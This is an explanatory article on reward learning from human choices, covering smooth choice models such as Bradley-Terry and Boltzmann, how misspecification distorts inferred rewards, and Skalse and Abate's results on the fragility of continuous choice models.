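# Smooth Choice Models and the Fragility of Learned Rewards

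## What is a smooth choice model, and what would it mean for a learned reward to be fragile?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose. Its best-known use is in training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a program fits a score to their comparisons, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Roboticists apply the same idea to people's demonstrations of a task, and economists apply it to what people buy, calling it revealed preference.

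All of these methods have to infer what people want from what they choose. People do not always pick what they like best, so the methods usually rely on a formula for how often someone will pick an option, given how much they like each one. Most such formulas are smooth, meaning that a small change in how much someone likes an option makes a small change in how often they pick it. Smoothness makes the formulas easy to fit to data, but it may also let a small mismatch between the formula and the person produce a large error about what the person wants. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, argue that nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so if small errors in the model can ruin the inference, "the entire framework of reward learning seems ill-fated".

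### From wants to choices and back

Suppose a person buys either soup or a sandwich for lunch at the same counter every day. A *reward* assigns each option a number that measures how much she wants it, such as 3 for soup and 2 for the sandwich. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Her policy covers one situation and two actions. A *choice model* is a rule that turns any reward into a policy (some papers call it a behavioural model or a human model).

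The crudest choice model has her take the higher reward every time. She then eats soup daily whether the gap between the two rewards is 1 or 100. A *smooth choice model* instead lets the probability of soup rise gradually with the gap, and the curve that turns the gap into a probability is the *link function*. Other curves are possible, but the most common is the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley-Terry model:

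p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/s))

Here p is the probability that she picks soup, the gap is the reward of soup minus the reward of the sandwich, and s is the *noise scale*, which sets how large the gap has to be before her choices become reliable. With her gap of 1, p is 0.98 when s is 0.25, 0.73 when s is 1, and 0.56 when s is 4, which is close to a coin toss.

Most papers write the inverse of s as beta and call it the rationality parameter. Choices approach perfect optimality as beta goes to infinity and become uniformly random at beta = 0 (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*). Developers typically use one constant beta for all annotators and comparisons, which Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*.

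The probabilities in this formula depend only on the gap between the rewards, divided by s. For the same s, rewards of 103 and 102 give the same probabilities as 3 and 2. Doubling both the gap and s also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from her choices alone whether she has a strong preference or just chooses with little randomness. Learners usually get around this by fixing s, often at 1.

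Running the formula backwards turns a probability into a gap:

gap = s · ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, and its logarithm is the log-odds. If she takes soup on 73 days out of 100, the odds are 73 to 27 and the inferred gap is 0.99, close to the true gap of 1.

With more than two options the same idea gives the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of option i is

p(i) = exp(r(i)/s) / [exp(r(1)/s) + exp(r(2)/s) + … + exp(r(n)/s)]

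where r(i) is the reward of option i. Add a salad with reward 1 to the menu, keep s = 1, and the probabilities become 0.67 for soup, 0.24 for the sandwich and 0.09 for the salad. She still picks soup 2.7 times as often as the sandwich, exactly as before the salad arrived.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that the formula fits many kinds of behaviour besides choosing from a menu, once someone specifies the set of options. A comparison is a choice between two things shown to the person. A demonstration is a choice among all the courses of action the person could have taken. Switching off a robot is a choice between doing so and leaving it running. For tasks with many steps, a common version applies the formula at each step and replaces the reward of an action with the total future reward expected from it.

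### Fitting a reward to a record of choices

A learner sees only a record of choices, not p itself. The standard method, maximum likelihood, looks for the reward that makes that record most probable. For 73 soups and 27 sandwiches, the logarithm of the record's probability is 73·ln p + 27·ln(1 − p). This is −69.3 for a gap of 0, −66.7 for a gap of 2, and −58.3 for a gap of 0.99, which is the maximum. Large systems do the same thing with a neural network in place of a single number. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and fitted a network whose outputs, summed over each clip, served as the rewards. For chatbots, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one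 score per answer. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the current scores assign to the preferred answer, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total. With demonstrations the penalty is the same, except that p is the probability of the action the person took in that situation.

### When the person does not follow the formula

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the choice model that the learner assumes and the way the person actually chooses. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it in terms of the person's true reward R* and real choice rule g, which together produce her behaviour, g(R*). The learner assumes a rule f and settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). If f and g differ, the learner's model is misspecified, and R′ may differ from R* even with unlimited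 data.

Inattention is the most familiar departure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes all but vanish when the gap is large. Real annotators misclick and daydream at any gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which changes the probability from p to 0.9p + 0.05 and caps it at 0.95. A learner that leaves out this correction will read a true gap of 5 as 2.8, and a true gap of 10 as 2.9. (The 10% was itself an assumption. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, from 2022, fits the random share to data instead and remarks that the earlier paper gave no reason for its figure.)

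Attention can also vary from one comparison to the next, which can make the learned reward rank the options in the wrong order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) has an example with three options whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The person attends closely when comparing B with C and hardly at all when A is involved. With one choice of numbers for this example, she picks A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5% of the time, and B over C 62% of the time. The log-odds are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. No set of rewards can produce all three, because A's lead over C would have to be 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. If all three pairs come up equally often, maximum likelihood spreads the discrepancy evenly and gives rewards of about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B gets the highest learned reward, even though the person wants A most and picks it more often than not over either alternative.

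Short-sightedness is a second departure. Chan and colleagues simulated a person in a small grid world who plans only a few steps ahead. The person walked to a nearby reward because another reward lay beyond the planning horizon. A Boltzmann learner assumes that the person weighed both rewards, so it infers that the nearby one cannot be much smaller than the distant one, even though the walk gives no information about how the two compare.

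The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack beside them. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. At the lunch counter, suppose the soup sells out before the customer arrives on one day in five and the learner does not know. Her share of soup falls from 73% to 58%, and the inferred gap falls from 1 to 0.34. If the soup sells out on two days in five, the inferred gap is −0.25, and the learner wrongly concludes that she prefers sandwiches.

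Better models can reduce these mismatches but probably never eliminate them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how people's preferences relate to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. It therefore matters how much misspecification a learner can tolerate.

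### The same slip at three points on the curve

The inverse formula gives a first idea of the answer. Suppose s = 1 and a small departure from the model changes the share of soup choices by about one percentage point.

| Share of soup choices | Change in share | Inferred gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 → 0.495 | −0.010 | +0.02 → −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.70 → 0.71 | +0.010 | 0.85 → 0.90 | +0.05 |
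| 0.99 → 0.999 | +0.009 | 4.6 → 6.9 | +2.3 |

The middle row looks harmless under any reading of "fragile". The top row is in the region of *near-indifference*, where the probabilities are close to equal. The reward gap hardly moves, but it changes sign, so the learner now infers that she prefers the sandwich. The bottom row is in *saturation*, where the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and hardly respond to the reward. The order of the options stays the same there, but the gap grows by half because she ate one sandwich in a thousand lunches instead of ten sandwiches.

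### What counts as a large error

Which of these rows is the bad one depends on how one measures the error, and researchers have used at least three measures.

The simplest measure of error is the plain distance between the two rewards, which makes the bottom row some sixty times worse than the top one. But Skalse and Abate show that plain distance can mislead in both directions. Multiplying every reward by a thousand makes the distance enormous, although every policy keeps its rank. Reversing the sign of a very small reward gives a tiny distance, although it reverses every ranking. They prefer to measure whether two rewards rank policies alike, using the STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1, ignores scale, and equals 0 exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. By this measure the top row is a complete reversal, while the bottom row has no error because the two rewards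 rank policies identically when only two lunches are on offer.

The third measure is regret, which is what someone loses by acting on the wrong reward. It equals the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy that looked best, both measured in the true reward. If the true gap is +0.02 and an assistant orders the sandwich, the loss is 0.02 per lunch, too small for anyone to notice. The error in the bottom row causes no loss as long as the assistant only picks between soup and sandwich, but it causes losses once the assistant has to make trade-offs. Suppose the true gap is 4.6, the learned gap is 6.9, and the assistant can replace a certain sandwich with a 20% chance of soup, at a nuisance the person would rate at 1.1. The chance is worth 0.92 to her, but the assistant values it at 1.38, so it makes the swap and leaves her 0.18 worse off.

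Mistakes between options that a person chooses about equally often can also lose a lot of reward. Choosing the sandwich loses only 0.02 if her even split between the two lunches means she values them almost equally. In the three-option example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the probabilities were close together because the person was not paying attention. An assistant that relies on the fitted reward picks B, worth 1, over A, worth 2, and so loses half of the range between the best and worst options.

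Regret also depends on where the learned reward is used. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who prefers A to B to C and a learner that has B and C the wrong way round. The mistake has no effect while A is available, but without A the system chooses C, the worst of the three. They prove that regret is small when their measure of the distance between rewards is small, provided that the measure covers the situations that will come up. Small regret does not guarantee a small distance, because in an environment where actions make no difference, regret is zero however wrong the reward is. For a related reason, Hong and colleagues measured the distance between reward parameters instead of regret. Without knowing the environment, they could not bound regret, because some environments magnify small disagreements between rewards.

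The choice of measure also matters for today's chatbots. Developers often grade reward models by how often the models rank pairs of answers correctly on a benchmark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that this accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 was a poor predictor of which reward model would train the better chatbot, and much worse than accuracy on prompts like those used in training.

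### Two forms of the claim

The suspicion that smoothness makes learned rewards fragile can mean two quite different things.

The weak form is that at least one smooth choice model is fragile. For that model, there is a fixed error size E such that, for every tolerance δ > 0, however small, there is a true reward for which the inferred reward can be off by more than E even though no choice probability differs from the model's by more than δ.

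The strong form of the claim is that every choice model from which a learner can recover rewards has the defect just described, because its probabilities respond to rewards in the way that recovery requires. If so, fragility would be unavoidable when learning rewards from choices, whatever formula the model used.

Neither form specifies how to measure error, and either could be true under one measure and false under another. One example is enough to establish the weak form, but the strong form needs an argument that covers every learnable model, and one learnable model that keeps errors small for every reward would refute it. The published results are mixed. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Hong and colleagues construct small biases that cause large errors, but they also prove that the expected error grows at most in proportion to the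 mismatch if the choice probabilities meet a condition on how they curve as the reward changes. The proof does not establish whether real people meet that condition, and a simple navigation task in the same paper violates it.

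## Why does reward learning rely on noisy, graded choices?

Some of the first work on learning rewards from behaviour avoided smooth choice models by assuming that people always take the option they want most. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to extract a reward from "observed, optimal behavior" and found that many different rewards made the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy.

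### A person who never errs

In this noiseless model, the lunch customer picks soup with probability 0 when the gap is negative and probability 1 when it is positive. Her choices can't reveal the size of the gap, because changing the size without changing the sign leaves these probabilities the same.

Tasks with many steps have the same problem. For a fixed policy, the total future reward of an action is a weighted sum of the rewards in the situations that follow it, so requiring the observed action to be the best one everywhere gives a list of linear inequalities. If a reward satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of it, and so does the sum of any two rewards that satisfy them. The solutions therefore form a cone. Its tip is the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

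Ng and Russell dealt with this by picking, among all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from its alternatives. Linear programming can find such a reward efficiently. But the researchers supplied the rule for picking it, and the observed behaviour gives no reason to prefer that reward to the others in the cone.

Real records also contain mistakes. Under the noiseless model, the customer's record of 73 soups and 27 sandwiches has probability zero unless the gap is exactly 0, where she is indifferent and may pick either. Fitting the record strictly would therefore imply that she has no preference, although she picks soup nearly three times as often. A learner could instead minimize the number of wrong predictions, which is 27 for every positive gap and 73 for every negative one. This correctly ranks soup above sandwiches, but the count changes only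 at a gap of 0. Its gradient is zero everywhere else, so it can't be used to train a neural network, which learns by following gradients.

### Order without size

Noiseless choices between sure outcomes give only *ordinal* information, meaning which option is better. *Cardinal* information also includes how large the differences in reward are relative to each other. Suppose one customer has rewards of 10 for A, 9 for B and 0 for C, and another has 10, 1 and 0. Without noise, both always choose A over B, B over C and A over C, so their choices are identical.

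Now the counter offers a mystery bag that contains A or C with equal probability. The bag is worth 5 to both customers. The one who values B at 9 should keep B, and the one who values it at 1 should take the bag. An assistant that has learned only the ranking of A, B and C can't tell which customer it is serving, and either guess could leave the customer 4 worse off.

Noise isn't the only possible source of cardinal information, because choices involving the bag can also provide it. Suppose A has reward 1, C has reward 0, and the bag contains A with probability q and C otherwise. A noiseless person takes the bag over B whenever q is greater than her reward for B. Each well-chosen q therefore halves the range in which that reward can lie, and ten such offers locate it to within a thousandth. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built their theory of utility on such gambles in 1944. *Choice Between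 Partial Trajectories* (2024) makes the related point that an endless sequence of events works like a gamble whose probabilities are the shares of time spent in each situation.

Comparisons of chatbot answers seldom include gambles, but training a chatbot still requires trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two models tested on three prompts. One model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. The other wins on the remaining two prompts, with improvements worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second, worse model by two to one. They prove that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons can always pick the best available model. Such trade-offs also arose in one of their training runs, where the fit got worse on 27% of the tracked prompts even as it improved overall.

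More data doesn't help in the worst case. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat a language model as a set of skills, with training determining which skill handles each query. They find that even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons, for any training method, some set of preferences leaves the trained model worse than the best attainable one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of skills. This result requires a model too limited to treat each query separately. If the model could pick the best skill for every query, knowing the order of the skills on each query would be enough.

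### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study the same problem for comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people compare *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the noiseless partial-return model is not identifiable.

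Their counterexample is a choice between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky one, which wins or loses with equal probability. Losing gives a reward of −10. If winning gives 11, the risky action's average reward is 0.5 and the person should take it. If winning gives 9, the average is −0.5 and she should not. In both situations she prefers the clip with the win to the safe clip, and the safe clip to the clip with the loss, so her comparisons can't show which action is best.

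The failure can occur without chance. Suppose a direct exit has a penalty of 10, and a detour takes two steps with a penalty of 4 each. The detour is better, with a total penalty of 8. If each step's penalty were 6, the total would be 12 and the direct exit would be better. But a person who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases, since 4 and 6 are both less than 10.

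Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare *regret*, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best decisions available. With a win of 11, the risky action has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. With a win of 9, the values are swapped, so the comparisons now differ. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable with or without noise.

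The regret model requires the person to know which decisions are optimal and to prefer a good bet that lost to a safe choice that turned out fine. It predicted people's choices better than partial return did in a delivery game, but the game had no chance events, so it did not test whether people have that preference. The proof also guarantees the right optimal policies only in the task where the comparisons were made. For example, noiseless comparisons of regret are the same whether a win is worth 11 or 1000, but if the probability of winning then drops to 30%, the gamble is bad with the first prize and excellent with the second.

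### How noise reveals size

Suppose the person compares partial returns again, but with Bradley-Terry noise and a noise scale of 5. If the win is worth 11, she prefers it to the safe outcome 90% of the time, and she prefers the safe outcome to the loss 88% of the time. The win must therefore be further above the safe outcome than the loss is below it, so a 50-50 gamble between the win and the loss is worth taking. If the win is worth 9, she prefers it to the safe outcome only 86% of the time, and the gamble is not worth taking. The frequency of her mistakes reveals the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which noiseless choices would not.

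This argument works for any link function that rises with the gap, not just the logistic curve, as long as the same curve applies to both comparisons. Converting the percentages into gaps, however, requires knowing the curve. A shared curve is a strong assumption. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people would almost unanimously choose to correct both an obvious spelling error and dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would give the two corrections equal importance. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair of answers, which is not enough to measure a frequency. The learner therefore has to pool comparisons that it treats as similar.

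Noise also gives the learner a gradient. With s = 1, the slope of the log-likelihood for the 100 lunches is 73 − 100p, the observed number of soups minus the predicted number. Its curvature is −100p(1 − p), which is negative for every gap, so the log-likelihood is concave and has a single peak. At a gap of 0, the slope is 23 and the curvature is −25. Dividing the slope by the size of the curvature gives an upward step of 0.92. Repeating the calculation there gives a gap of 0.993, close to the maximum at 0.995.

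The log-likelihood still has a single peak when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With a neural network it may have many peaks, but an optimizer can still follow its slope. The data must also be noisy. If the customer had bought soup on all 100 days, the log-likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew, so no finite gap would fit best.

Chan and colleagues measured the benefit of noise in simulations with 20 small random environments and 64 possible rewards. The learner, which had the correct model of each simulated person, learned more from people who followed the Boltzmann model with a beta of 10 (a noise scale of 0.1) than from people who planned perfectly. This happened because two different rewards often have the same optimal policy but lead to different patterns of mistakes. At extreme settings, though, the simulated irrationalities often made inference worse.

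### From Thurstone to McFadden

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of anything she judges varies from moment to moment along a bell curve. The closer together two things are, the more often she will confuse them, so the share of confusions measures the distance between them. In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee found the same pattern in choices between gambles. *Time will tell* (2018) reports that people did not always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but they chose it more often when the difference in utility was larger.

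In 1959, Duncan Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on the menu. He used this principle in place of a bell curve. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the menu. If the weight is exp(r/s), this is the Boltzmann model, which is why adding a salad in the earlier example left the odds between soup and sandwich unchanged.

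Daniel McFadden gave the formula an economic meaning in 1974. In his account, the customer always takes the option with the highest reward on that day, but that reward is a fixed part plus a random part that the researcher can't see. This noise need not be error on the customer's part, since she may want soup more on days when she has a cold. If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the result is exactly the Boltzmann model. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains how different distributions give different choice models.

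*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea from McFadden through John Rust's models of sequential choices to maximum-entropy methods for learning from demonstrations, and on to the training of chatbots. Under Luce's rule, choice probabilities determine the ratio of two options' weights, which gives the difference in their rewards only if the weights are exponentials of the rewards. Zhao and colleagues consider a model in which the rewards themselves are the weights. If two options have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, the first is chosen 75% of the time. The same is true for rewards of 0.09 and 0.03, although the difference in reward is ten times smaller. They prove that learning can fail badly under this model even with unlimited noisy comparisons.

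### Decisions under uncertainty

When outcomes are uncertain, people's choices can reveal how strongly they want things even if they make no random errors. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a patient who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c with treatment and q(1 − c) without it. The doctor therefore minimizes expected loss by treating whenever q is at least c.

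A doctor who treats at a probability of 0.3 but not at 0.2 has a c between those values. The learner only has to find the point where her decisions switch, and for this it needs to see patients near that point. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, to find c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how densely the patients' probabilities cluster around c. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, the learner needs 738. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. And if every diagnosis is certain, all doctors act alike whatever their c, and no number of decisions will reveal it.

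As with the mystery bag, this works because each patient is a gamble with known odds. The learner must have the right q for every patient, and in the basic result the doctor must never make a mistake. Laidlaw and Russell relax the second requirement somewhat. If the doctor ignores some of the evidence and the learner doesn't know which, the learner can still recover c under further conditions, but the number of decisions it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

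### Three meanings of "enables learning"

When people say that smoothness makes rewards learnable, they may mean that it helps with identification, with optimisation or with statistical efficiency.

A reward is *identified* if unlimited data would determine it. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the best policy can remain undetermined if the link function is a step, or if the learner does not know which of two link functions is correct. Noise isn't always necessary for identification, as gambles and comparisons of regret show, and it isn't always sufficient. Knox and colleagues describe a walker who loses 1 with every step until she reaches a goal. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, she gains 1 each time and should avoid the goal forever. But the added amounts cancel in comparisons of equally long clips, so all choice probabilities stay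 the same, with or without noise.

Demonstrations also leave some rewards undetermined. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that in a task with 10 situations and 2 actions in each, a complete record of Boltzmann behaviour fixes only 10 of the 20 unknown rewards. Observing the same person in a sufficiently different environment can determine the rest, up to a constant. Even without that second environment, the smooth Boltzmann model narrows down the rewards much more than the noiseless model does, because it gives equations rather than only inequalities.

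*Optimisation* concerns whether a computer can find the reward by following gradients. This requires the learner's model to be smooth, whether or not the person's choices are noisy. For tasks with many steps, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus for randomness to the person's objective, which turns her best policy into a Boltzmann policy. The best policy is then unique, and its value changes differentiably with the reward. They also show that fitting the reward by minimising how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible is a convex problem, so it has no false minima. Maximum likelihood loses this guarantee in general when the environment contains chance events.

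*Statistical efficiency* concerns how many choices the learner needs. With Bradley-Terry noise, the typical error in an estimated gap after n comparisons is about s/√(n·p(1 − p)), so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The error is smallest at an intermediate amount of noise. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate a true gap of 5 with a typical error of 0.1, if the learner knows s.

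| Noise scale s | Probability of choosing the better option | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99995 | 551,000 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 5,700 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 12,700 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 43,000 |

With too little noise, the person almost never makes the mistakes that reveal the gap's size, and with too much, her choices hardly depend on the gap. Wang and colleagues show that if the slope of the link function is at least α over the whole range of possible gaps, the number of comparisons their method needs grows at most with 1/α². This bound is pessimistic for the logistic curve. Choices vary less where the curve is flat, so the formula above grows only with 1/α when s = 1.

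Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a similar rate for demonstrations. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in its parameters falls in proportion to 1/n. This guarantee holds even if the person does not follow the assumed model, but the error is then measured from the best-fitting reward within the model. More data brings the learner closer to that reward, which may be far from what the person wants.

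## Does continuity by itself make the inferred reward fragile?

More data does not correct a wrong choice model, so it matters how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that, for any continuous choice model, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's choice probabilities and the model's can lead the learner to a reward that ranks policies in exactly the wrong order.

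The proof uses no property of the choice model except continuity, so it covers the Boltzmann model and every smooth alternative. But it also relies on a particular way of measuring the distance between rewards, and on rewards that barely distinguish between policies.

### Comparing rewards by how they rank policies

A policy's value is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. If the *discount rate* γ is 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

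The simplest change multiplies every reward by the same positive number. *Potential shaping* gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These additions cancel over a whole path, except for a term that depends only on the starting point, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. The remaining change, *redistribution*, raises the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lowers it for another, keeping the action's average reward the same.

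The STARC distance ignores all of these changes. Its calculation has three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and redistribution, take the shortest, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. This is the part of the reward that affects the ranking of policies, or the *ranking part* for short.
2. Divide the ranking part by its length, which removes the scale. If the ranking part is zero, leave it alone.
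3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The lunch counter has only one situation, so potential shaping adds the same number to every option. The ranking part is then each reward minus the average. If soup, sandwich and salad have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking part is (1, 0, −1). Dividing it by its length, 1.41, gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). If the learner swaps the rewards of the sandwich and the salad, it gets (0.71, −0.71, 0), and the STARC distance is 0.5. If it reverses the order of all three, the distance is 1.

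In general, the distance is the sine of half the angle between the two ranking parts. Skalse and Abate's formula gives 0.71 for a right angle and 0.5 for 60 degrees, although they describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards. The distance is also 0.5 between any reward that ranks some policies above others and a reward that gives all policies the same value.

They justify this measure by its relation to regret. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another because the learned reward ranks the second at least as high. The largest possible loss in true reward, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. Any other measure that bounds the loss above and below in this way agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Because the loss is relative to that range, switching from the best policy to the worst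 counts as a total loss even when the two differ very little in true reward.

### Small departures and the separating property

As before, the learner assumes a rule f and the person follows a rule g. Skalse and Abate call g a *δ-perturbation* of f if the policies that f and g produce are at most δ apart for every reward. They call f *ε-robust to δ-perturbation* if the learned reward is within ε of the true one whichever of these perturbations the person follows, including f itself. They exclude people whose behaviour f could not produce under any reward, because algorithms differ in how they respond to data that is impossible under their model.

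Finite data have a similar effect to a perturbation. After 10,000 lunches, the observed share of soup typically differs from the true probability by about half a percentage point, even if the customer follows the formula perfectly.

The theory also depends on a definition of separation. A choice model is *ε/δ-separating* if any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. Continuity constrains the model in the opposite direction by requiring nearby rewards to produce nearby policies.

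Their Theorem 2 states that a model is ε-robust to δ-perturbation exactly when it is ε/δ-separating. To see why separation implies robustness, suppose f is ε/δ-separating, the person's true reward is R\*, and the learner settles on R′. Because R′ fits her behaviour, f(R′) equals g(R\*), which is within δ of f(R\*). If R′ and R\* were more than ε apart, f would map them to policies more than δ apart, so they are within ε of each other.

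Now suppose f is not separating. Then two rewards more than ε apart have policies that differ by no more than δ. Imagine a person who, under each of these rewards, behaves as f predicts for the other, and follows f under all other rewards. She never departs from f by more than δ, but if her true reward is one of the two, the learner infers the other.

This imaginary person is contrived, but a single such pair of rewards is enough for f to fail. The definition therefore describes the worst case and does not measure how often a learner would meet such a pair.

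### Opposite rewards, almost the same behaviour

Theorem 3 in the same paper states that no continuous choice model is ε/δ-separating for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. If a reward R ranks some policies above others, then for every positive number e, the rewards eR and −eR rank policies in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1. As e shrinks, both rewards approach zero, so a continuous model assigns them policies close to the one it assigns to the zero reward, and therefore close to each other.

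In the lunch counter example, suppose R assigns 0.5 to soup and −0.5 to the sandwich, so the gap between them under eR is e. The Bradley-Terry model with s = 1 then gives the following numbers.

| e | Share of soup under eR | Share of soup under −eR | Difference | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.050 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.005 | 1 |
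| 0.001 | 0.50025 | 0.49975 | 0.0005 | 1 |

For any δ, the two shares are within δ of each other when e is small enough. A different link function that is continuous at a gap of zero would change the middle columns but not the outcome.

The exact condition for the Boltzmann model's error to stay within ε helps to explain the result. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate show that the person must behave exactly as a Boltzmann chooser with a slightly different reward would. Apart from changes that leave the ranking the same, this reward may differ from hers by at most sin(2·arcsin ε) times the length of her ranking part. For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 20% of that length. For rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking part has length 1.41, so the limit is 0.28. If all three rewards were a hundred times smaller, the limit would be 0.0028.

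Departures in behaviour do not shrink in this way. Near indifference with s = 1, a departure of one percentage point moves the inferred reward gap by about 0.04, however small the true gap is. If the rewards are small enough, this shift exceeds the limit.

### Why fixing the size of the reward does not help

The counterexample uses rewards close to zero, which Skalse and Abate acknowledge may be unlikely, both as a description of a person and as the output of a learning algorithm. They prove that the fragility remains even if only rewards of some fixed length c are allowed.

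Two rewards of the same length c can be arbitrarily close and still rank policies in opposite orders, because potential shaping can add any amount of length to a reward without changing how it ranks policies. Let R be a nonzero reward orthogonal to every reward that values all policies equally, and let P be a reward made only of potential shaping. By Pythagoras, P + eR and P − eR have the same length, and P can be chosen to make that length c. P doesn't affect the ranking, so the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, and they approach each other as e shrinks.

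Suppose rewards at the lunch counter must have length 10. Soup and the sandwich could then have rewards of 7.081 and 7.061, or the reverse. Nearly all of the length comes from the 7.07 that both lunches share, which has no effect on choices. Soup's reward is 0.02 higher than the sandwich's in the first case and 0.02 lower in the second, so its share of choices is 50.5% or 49.5%. A departure of one percentage point therefore reverses the ranking, as before.

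A minimum length fails for the same reason. The common practice of normalising rewards also fails for this reason if it normalises the whole reward instead of its ranking part.

### Bounding the part that affects the ranking

Restricting the length of the ranking part itself does help. This argument is an addition to Skalse and Abate's, though it relies on one of their theorems. If every allowed reward has a ranking part with length between a and b, where a is greater than zero and b is finite, then the Boltzmann model is separating, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that policies within δ of each other come from rewards within ε of each other.

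Suppose it were not. Then for some ε there would be pairs of allowed rewards at least ε apart whose policies were arbitrarily close. We can list such pairs so that the distance between their policies tends to zero, and keep only their ranking parts, since the Boltzmann policy depends on nothing else. These ranking parts lie in a closed and bounded set of finite dimension. Such a set is *compact*, meaning that any infinite list of its members has a sublist that converges to a member. So a sublist of these pairs converges to a limiting pair, r and r′.

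The Boltzmann model is continuous, so r and r′ must produce exactly the same policy. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards have the same Boltzmann policy only if they differ by potential shaping and redistribution, which means that their ranking parts are identical. Hence r = r′. But the STARC distance changes continuously as long as the ranking parts stay away from zero, so r and r′ must still be at least ε apart. This is a contradiction. (It is the standard proof that a continuous one-to-one map on a compact set has a continuous inverse.)

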